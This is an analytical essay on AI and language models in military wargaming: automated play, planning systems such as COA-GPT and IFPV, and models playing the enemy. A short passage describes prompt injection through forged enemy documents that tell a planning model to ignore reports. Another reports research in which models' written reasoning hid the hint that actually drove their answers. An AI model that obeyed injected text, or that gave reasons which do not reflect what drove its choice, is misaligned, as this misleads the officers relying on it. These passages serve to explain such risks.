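Automated play can also test the assumptions behind a scenario. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a crisis game that China always wins because it begins with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position. Eight yes-or-no assumptions about the start give 256 scenarios, of which people usually have time to play only a few. Computers could run each one 100 times in about 11 days, and analysts could see which assumptions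 decide the result.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that repetition may also produce new ideas, because a program might come across an unfamiliar strategy in millions of games that a person has no time to play. In a combat simulation, though, analysts would have to check that each new strategy does not just exploit an error in the model.

However, running an agent more times does not show what people would do. Suppose the organisers want to know whether a brigade commander would give up the crossing after losing a company. If they put 12 experienced officers in that position and nine give up the crossing, the true share among such officers could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Running an agent 10,000 times would measure its own rate of giving up to within a percentage point, but that rate would be evidence about officers only if someone had already shown that the agent decides as they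 do. Showing that would take data on officers' decisions, which the game was meant to supply.

### The players' reasons

In *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025) give another reason why wargames about decisions need people. They treat a wargame as a thought experiment in which players combine their experience, facts and theories into a mental model of the situation and base their decisions on it. The results are valid if the decisions faithfully reflect those models, even if the decisions fail.

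Success is a poor guide partly because a sound decision can fail on the roll of a die. Players can also reach the same decision for different reasons. One officer might send the reserve to the bridge because he thinks Red has no artillery left, and another because she doubts that the upstream bank can support a tank. The game's records would show the same move, so the organisers have to find out what the players were thinking. Ellison and Shepherd acknowledge that this is a serious, unsolved problem, because decisions only loosely indicate the thinking behind them.

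Ellison and Shepherd conclude that AI can only ever play a supporting role in wargaming, provided that the main purpose of wargaming is to assess and improve human decision-making. That condition holds when a wargame is used to teach officers or study how they make decisions, but not when it is used to search for new tactics. They also say that their emphasis on human players partly reflects traditional practice, and their paper does not cover projects that pit AI opponents against people.

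A RAND experiment gives an example of what players contribute. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore, et al., 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to represent a fight between American and Russian companies. The AI was in the simulated vehicles, and people made all the players' decisions. They played a baseline game and then one with AI-enabled vehicles, under rules that included countermeasures such as jamming.

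The players found that, compared with crewed and fully autonomous vehicles, remotely operated ones had clear weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit. They used robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait. They also discussed which limitations engineers would have to reduce before commanders would accept such a system. A trained agent might have discovered the bait tactic, but engineers could not have learned from its win rate what would put a commander off. Two games are far too few to measure how much the vehicles help, and Tarraf and colleagues say the realism could improve.

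D. Sean Barnett, who worked on the experiment, says in CDA Institute's *D. Sean Barnett* that commercial games can represent AI systems well at a broad level, such as vehicles manoeuvring on a battlefield. He says they are less suited to showing how the systems work in detail, which requires much more data.

The way a game presents war may also change its players' decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a 2021 hypothesis by Emery that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames are more likely to escalate, even to nuclear use, because they hide the ethical and other non-material consequences of conflict. If Emery is right, moving a game from a table to a screen can change its result even when the same people play. An agent considers such consequences only if its designers include them in the reward.

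### Is it still a wargame?

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a *matrix game* as a professional would. In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions would achieve, and an umpire or the group judges the arguments. She says that good designers treat a wargame as an expensive, one-off research project about a process, and that how the game ends may matter less than how it got there. She also thinks that human players' grudges, personal preferences and lapses of memory make games more like real conflicts.

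Cohen's prediction about what models will never do is weakly supported, because it relies mainly on her own knowledge of the profession and on recent misbehaviour by AI systems. Her account of what professional games are for is more persuasive, because it agrees with the Ministry of Defence's emphasis on players' decisions. It is a good reason to keep human players in a game about a political crisis, but it matters much less in a comparison of two missiles, where the personal motives of Red's commander are irrelevant.

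Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* asks whether a game still counts as a wargame when an AI plays it. The answer depends partly on the definition. Perla's 2008 definition, which Ellison and Shepherd adapted, requires decisions by human players, while the Ministry's refers to players without specifying that they are human. But the Ministry distinguishes wargames from simulations, and a program with agents on both sides is hard to tell apart from a simulation.

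The label matters because a minister who reads that "the wargame showed Red withdrawing" may assume that experienced officers playing Red chose to withdraw. If an agent chose it because its reward penalised losses, the finding is much weaker evidence about the enemy. The Ministry considers wargames and simulations most effective in combination, with a wargame identifying the issues that a simulation can then examine in detail. An automated study of the river crossing could start from the three or four turning points that officers found in a human game.

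### Helping without playing

Agents can be useful in a wargame without playing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming* (Knack and Powell, 2023), a Dstl-funded review for the Alan Turing Institute, gives a long list of possible techniques for designing games, running them, analysing them and handling their logistics. It separates narrow, specialised uses from "high-risk, high-reward" ones in running games and analysing the data.

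Knack and Powell discussed technical barriers such as the lack of a valid method, users' excessive trust in the software and the difficulty of establishing what caused a result, as well as non-technical barriers such as accountability and slow procurement. They also recommended research into how wargames produce knowledge and how players decide, so that new tools would "augment rather than add uncertainty" to the results. Ellison (2023) quoted this recommendation at a wargaming conference, and his later paper with Shepherd responds to it. For strategic games, Knack and Powell wanted researchers to identify the values that decision-makers apply and the measurable factors that affect the outcome.

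Practitioners have so far found it easier to name modest uses for AI than ambitious ones. Slides from Connections UK, a conference for professional wargamers, suggest AI for routine messages and map icons, where little is at stake, and for drafting scenarios or summarising literature, where people can review the work. The slides also include high-stakes tasks if people can robustly validate the results and no other method is practical, but they have only three question marks in place of examples.

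In November 2025, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre ran its first AI-enabled wargame experiment to find out whether people and AI can work together in such games. The experiment used AI in every part of the game at once, which gives a broad view of the problems but makes it harder to tell which use of AI helped or hurt.

Knack and Powell warn that even a helpful assistant may reduce the pressure on players to decide. Suppose that software recommends where to send the reserve on every turn and the officers accept nine recommendations in ten. If they will have the same software in war, the organisers have learned something important about how they will use it. Otherwise, the officers have practised the wrong job, and the organisers still don't know where those officers would have sent the reserve without it.

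## Which of these obstacles do language models remove?

An officer can ask a language model where to send the reserve even though the model has never fought a simulated battle. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous amount of text, including field manuals, military histories and arguments about strategy. They then train it, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. Given the brigade's order, a list of its units and a description of the river, the model can write three courses of action in about a minute, with reasons for each.

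An ordinary RL agent, such as Corbett's squad, starts by acting at random. A language model skips this phase because its first attempt already resembles plans that people have written. But a plan that resembles a good one can still fail, and a staff still faces most of the earlier obstacles when it tries to find out whether the plan will work.

### Cicero talked and a planner decided

Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent for *Diplomacy*, was an early system that combined language and planning. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Cicero's language model, tuned on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote its side of the negotiations. A planner predicted the other six players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose Cicero's moves, and gave those to the language model so that its messages would fit the plan. Other programs discarded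 messages that made no sense.

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. But a planner chose its moves, not the language model. The planner still depended on a forward model to look ahead, which was possible because *Diplomacy* has short, exact rules. When Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games with people in 2024, they found that Cicero was strong because of its moves and was worse than people at persuasion and deception.

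Most of the newer military systems ask the language model to write the plan itself.

### One author for ten units

Ten units on a small map have about 10^80 possible joint orders, but a language model never lists them. It can coordinate three companies in one sentence, such as "A Company feints at the bridge at 0200 while B and C Companies cross upstream". Agents that each learn to control one company may never discover a joint attack, but this problem doesn't arise when one model writes all the orders.

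In COA-GPT, a system that Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory presented in 2024, an officer describes the mission in words, with or without a map image, and GPT-4 returns an order for each unit within seconds. The officer can comment, and the model revises the plan. In a version of StarCraft II adapted to represent a ground attack, COA-GPT scored higher than RL agents trained for the scenario, though it lost more of its own troops. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are less useful than the findings that the system plans quickly and needs no training on the scenario.

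The IFPV planner of Huang and colleagues divides planning among four parts. The first proposes routes, the second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and the third assigns aircraft, targets and launch times. The fourth is an ordinary rule-checking program. If a plan requires an aircraft to fire more missiles than it carries, for example, this program reports the violation and the planner repairs it.

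Huang and colleagues tested the plans in a two-dimensional simulator, in which bombers and fighters try to destroy a command centre behind layers of air defence. Each battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. The attackers follow a fixed plan, while the defenders react. The table shows how often plans from each source succeeded against the strongest defender.

| Source of the plan | Sparse defences | Dense defences |
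|---|---|---|
| IFPV's four-part planner | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 48% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 44% | 53% |
| GLM-5 alone | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking alone | 4% | 1% |

The four-part planner did best, but the choice of language model mattered more. Two of the models did better against the denser defences, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The headline 19.4% improvement in mission success comes from another test against a simpler defender, in which success rose 14 percentage points, from 72% for a single model to 86% for the full planner.

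In the same test, the planner succeeded only 65% of the time without its route-finding part, which is worse than one model writing the whole plan in one go. Routes past overlapping missile ranges depend on geometry, which language models have often handled badly. Stronger models released since then may need less help. The rule-checker will probably stay useful, because a long plan has many places to go wrong. If a model gets each of 40 waypoints right 99% of the time, about a third of its plans still contain at least one error. The subtle mistakes in the Air Force's planning trials were of this kind.

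The number of possible orders no longer prevents a program from producing a joint plan for many units, and the difficulty is now in checking the plan.

### Simulators return as examiners

A staff comparing three plans might simulate each one 100 times. If a run takes an hour, that is 300 hours of computing, which 50 machines could finish within the six hours that Corbett allows a small unit's leader. Matching AlphaStar's amount of practice would take about 10.5 million such runs. Using a language model to propose plans therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 35,000, which makes a slow military simulator usable.

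Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has built its generative wargaming work, GenWar, around this idea. A user states in ordinary language what a side wants to do, and the language model turns this into inputs for AFSIM, the Pentagon simulator that Zhang and colleagues used for RL. AFSIM computes the movement and combat, and the language model helps people interpret the results. Language models can also act as advisers or play the enemy. APL announced the work in 2025 and planned a laboratory for it in 2026. The main promised benefit is that staffs could set up and run wargames in days instead of months.

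Thunderforge applies a similar combination to planning for whole theatres of war. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. According to Corbett, it combines language models with battle-management systems such as Anduril's Lattice and is intended for large staffs under senior commanders. Public accounts describe its aims in far more detail than its results, so it is evidence that the military wants such tools, but not yet that they produce better plans.

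Connecting a detailed simulator to people is still hard. The US Naval War College did this in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the college's games normally move in turns. Players write orders, umpires carry them out, experts decide the outcome of combat, and the game jumps ahead in time. The new simulation tools, which worked out which ships each side had found and was tracking, created pressure to adjudicate almost continuously instead. They also needed more computers, specialists and floor space.

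A slow simulator also becomes a problem again if the staff wants many plans or many revisions. If the model uses the simulator's results to rewrite its plan 100 times, with 100 runs for each version, the runs take 10,000 hours of computing, or more than eight days on the same 50 machines. Using a language model to play the enemy adds nearly 17 hours to 300 battles run one after another, at 20 seconds a decision and ten decisions a battle.

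### The combat model is as wrong as before

Using a language model to propose plans doesn't correct errors in the simulator that tests them, so the optimiser's curse still applies. Picking the best of ten plans exaggerates the chosen plan's value less than picking the best of a million, so a staff that asks a model for a few plans and tests each once is less exposed to the curse than one that uses an RL agent. That advantage shrinks each time the model revises its plan to raise the simulated score.

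Huang and colleagues compared a language model's ranking of seven plans, based on their text, and human experts' ranking with the plans' results in a simulator. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's for five plans, and the language model's matched it for three. The model ranked highly one plan that failed badly against the simulated defences, but it also ranked first the plan that did best in the simulator, which the experts had ranked second.

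Huang and colleagues conclude that reading a plan cannot replace simulating it. That is reasonable for missile ranges and timing, but their comparison treats the results of a two-dimensional simulator with 20-second battles as the correct answer. When the experts preferred a different plan, the experiment cannot show whether they were wrong or had considered something the simulator leaves out.

Language models do offer a new way to check a simulator for important omissions. An RL agent trained in Dstl's simulator RET can't learn that tanks need fuel, because RET doesn't model it, but a language model's training text includes many accounts of armies that ran out. An officer could ask the language model which of RET's omissions would matter most for a 60-km flanking march, and it would very probably mention fuel. The check takes very little effort, but the officer couldn't tell from the answer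 whether the model had overlooked an omission.

### Text in place of records

Language models largely avoid the shortage of recorded military decisions because they learn from books and articles instead. But published text contains general knowledge about war and very little about how often a particular missile hits or what a particular brigade commander would do.

IFPV's defender has to predict numerically where aircraft will fly. Huang and colleagues tested seven general language models on this task, and the best was off by an average of 0.95 units on a map 260 units wide. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on battles from their own simulator, and the error fell to 0.18 units. However, the training data carry the simulator's mistakes.

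Developers of training tools face a similar shortage. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* reports that most realistic collections of military dialogue are proprietary. It recommends generating artificial examples with help from specialists and having the model look up doctrine in a database before it answers.

Language models' general knowledge can fail in a wargame. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the model justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention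 does not provide for such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A supervisor who was checking the model's moves for obvious errors let both through.

The institute used an off-the-shelf model that was well behind the newest ones, and a search tool might have prevented both errors. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, which can make the remaining ones harder to notice.

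### Reading reports and reading the enemy

Language models have one advantage over RL agents in the fog of war. An RL agent needs its observations in a fixed numerical form, whereas a language model can read a late, garbled radio message as it stands and consider whether it describes the same tanks as an earlier one. But a language model still cannot work out how often decoys fool a drone, and without an estimate of that rate, it has no sound basis for deciding whether a sighting should make a staff 90% or 53% confident that the tanks are real.

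Language models also have to be denied information that their side would not have. If a single model runs the whole game, the text it works from includes the hidden enemy positions. The design in *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* therefore uses two. A referee model holds the true situation and controls what each side learns and when. An opponent model receives only its own side's reports, records where each came from, and updates its estimate of the situation as reports arrive late or turn out to be false. This arrangement applies to text the observation filter that Goodman and colleagues wanted in simulators.

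IFPV gives limited evidence that deception can make a defender's learned predictions harmful. One plan succeeded 62% of the time against a defender that used no learned predictions, but 90% of the time against a defender with an ordinarily trained prediction model. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the model. When they trained it to give more weight to bombers and other valuable aircraft, the plan's success rate fell to 53%. They leave detecting deception to future work.

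Reading text also creates a weakness that game-playing agents did not have. An enemy can try to give the model instructions through a forged document or messages from a captured radio, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. A decoy can only make AlphaStar's successors detect a tank that isn't there, but a forged message might include an instruction for a planning model to ignore all reports from the north.

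### Learning a new game in minutes

Language models make changes in opponents and equipment easier to handle because people can describe the changes in words. An officer can tell a model in one sentence that the enemy's new drones are controlled through fibre-optic cables and have no radio link to jam, and the model can use that fact in its next plan without retraining. Someone still has to supply the drones' hit rate.

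The clearest measure of how fast language models learn unfamiliar rules is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game is a grid of coloured cells with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and finish without wasting many actions. People can solve all the games. At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

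On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it ran inside software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The gap between the scores means that the software around a model can matter as much as several months of progress in the model.

This weakens one of the main worries of 2020, that a ministry would have to pay to retrain an agent for every wargame. A model that can discover a game's rules as it plays may need only some practice with a new wargame's manual and interface. The results are also evidence that weak spatial reasoning is not a permanent limit, because the games are largely about shapes and positions on a grid.

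Results on ARC-AGI-3 are much weaker evidence about war than about games. An ARC-AGI-3 game immediately shows the player the true result of every action, and the player can restart a level. It also has no opponent who studies the player and prepares a surprise. A brigade commander may not know for a day whether a feint worked, and cannot replay the operation to find out what the enemy would otherwise have done.

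The US Marine Corps will soon have better evidence on adaptive opponents. Its online Mindgame Tournament puts military personnel, government civilians and contractors against software that plays the enemy. It runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* lists two scenarios in the professional edition of the *Command* wargame. One is a fight between carrier strike groups, and the other involves a drone swarm.

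The Marine Corps says the AI opponent in the Mindgame tournament relies on strategic reasoning and computational game theory (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). It is not primarily a language model. Its developer, Strategy Robot, is the company of Tuomas Sandholm, who led the work on the poker program Libratus. Only after playing can players use a language model, to discuss their game data and look for their own mistakes.

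People may play the software many times if licences permit, so the tournament could show whether they learn to exploit it. The scoreboard will be a poor guide to learning because each player's result is the average of their five best scores in each scenario, with a minimum of five games. If a player's scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the five best of 20 games will average about 62 even if the player never improves. The organisers would need to publish every game to show learning.

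### Plain words and hidden weights

A commander can give a language model the aim of an operation in a sentence, but the trade-offs have not gone away. IFPV accepts its mission in ordinary language and then ranks the finished plans with a formula:

score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation from the planned routes

The cost combines lost aircraft and spent ammunition, with a weight for each. Suppose that λ₁ is 1 and that only lost aircraft count towards the cost. Plan X succeeds 80% of the time and loses three aircraft on average, and plan Y succeeds 70% of the time and loses one. Plan Y scores higher whenever λ₂ is above 0.05, meaning that each lost aircraft counts for more than five percentage points of success. The developers choose λ₂, just as they would choose *w* for an RL agent.

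The Arctic game also had hidden weights. The institute told the model to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of institutions such as the defence ministry, and to subtract a penalty for the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model never made a nuclear threat, whereas nearly all of Payne's simulated crises went nuclear under scoring that rewarded aggression. The comparison is rough because the models and scenarios differed, but it is consistent with League and Dawson's view that the aims a game sets have a strong effect.

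Seemingly trivial changes to a language model's instructions can also change its output. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer a political survey as thousands of different Americans. Small changes in wording altered the results, and so did asking the identical question three months later. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a staff can easily repeat the test on its own orders. Language models therefore replace the problem of expressing the aim as a numerical reward with the problem of wording it well, though officers can at least read the wording.

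### Reasons that may not be the reasons

Language models may not remove the obstacle of explainability, even though they can explain their recommendations in terms any officer can follow. An RL agent that recommends the left flank gives no reason, whereas a language model might add that the wood hides the company from the missile team. But the model produces this explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may leave out what actually drove the choice.

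In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the river example, a model might recommend the left because the order mentions that the brigade commander likes it, but justify the choice by the cover in the wood.

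The rates will differ for newer models and for more complicated hints. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found later in 2025 that when a hint was complicated enough that a model had to work through it, the written reasoning nearly always showed that work. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of whether a simple hint influenced it.

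The explanations in the Arctic game had a simpler flaw. Each turn, the institute asked the model for a two- or three-sentence rationale and a line on what each Russian institution thought. According to Wolfe, the answers tended to describe what a move would achieve instead of why the model preferred it to the alternatives. The players said they could not interpret Russia's intentions, and interpreting an opponent's intentions is a large part of handling a real crisis. Wolfe wants future versions to list the options they rejected. That would help the umpires, though the model might write the list after it had effectively made its choice.

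Officers can check a language model's stated reason with a counterfactual test, as they would with an RL agent. They could run the request 20 times with the remark about the brigade commander and 20 times without it, then count the recommendations. If the model recommends the left 16 times with the remark and 6 times without it, the remark influenced the recommendation, regardless of the stated reason.

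Language models need repeated runs because the same request can produce different plans. A model normally picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. If ten requests give seven plans for the left and three for the right, the model's true rate of choosing the left could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Always taking the most probable word removes most of the variation, but the repeated answer may be no better than the others.

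A long record of results is also harder to build with a language model than with other software, because companies replace their models every few months.

### Playing other people

Language models have made the most difference in wargames played through discussion. Earlier automation had focused on games with numbers and fixed moves. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced *Snow Globe*, in which software, people or both can carry out any stage of a text-based game, from the scenario to the analysis. IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, built *Snow Globe*. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes AI characters that serve as allies or enemies in games for intelligence officers. The US Army War College also uses language models to write scenarios for its teaching games, according to its online journal War Room (2026).

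The Arctic game is the most informative trial of a language model playing the enemy, partly because outsiders judged it. Over five turns, the model blocked a Norwegian boarding party with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, stopped some oil exports and released staged film of the incident. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

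The attachés then assessed whether the behaviour was plausible, as did four experts on Russia who had not played. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable action and limited force, but found this Russia too rational. It escalated step by step, without the sudden, disproportionate acts or personal signals that the experts associate with the Kremlin, and its ministries cooperated without delays or corruption. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no visible purpose.

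Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. That explanation is plausible, but the trial could not test it because the institute ran one game with one set of instructions. No human team played Russia for comparison, so the judges could not say whether people would have done better. Wolfe acknowledges that an adversary's behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

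The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's experiment of the same month, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, tested more jobs. It had three phases:

- In the first, AI played a complete wargame alone. Its story held together, but it made critical errors in following the procedures.
- In the second, people and AI played together. The AI was good at teaching the rules and worse at carrying them out accurately.
- In the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format. The AI then followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

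The Centre's own wargaming staff ran the experiment, and their account includes no scores and mentions no outside judges. The result is still useful to designers because it suggests that part of the problem was how people had written the rules. A conventional program could also apply the movement and combat rules exactly, while the language model explains them.

Lack of variety may be the hardest problem to remove when a model stands in for people. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's simulated Americans were close to the real survey averages but differed from one another much less than real people did. A wargame organiser who asks a model to play 100 different brigade commanders may face the same problem. If nine of 12 real officers would give up a crossing, a model that gives it up 100 times out of 100 matches the majority but leaves out the view of the other three, whose reasons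 may be what the organisers most need to hear.

Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by the Australian practitioner James Moorhouse, proposes using language models as cheap, imperfect players. They would play a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, and people would then play a few careful games on the branches that turn out to matter. Moorhouse warns that the models give plausible but wrong rulings and depend heavily on how a scenario is framed. If they also play alike, thousands of runs may never reach the branch an unusual commander would have chosen, so organisers should let the human players leave the branches the models found.

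In Global 21, the Naval War College tried language models as analysts instead of players. It fed game data into MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and kept MAGE's findings separate from those of the human analysts so that it could compare them. Compton and colleagues report that such tools can struggle to recognise which individual decisions mattered and to separate important events from unimportant ones in a complicated battle.
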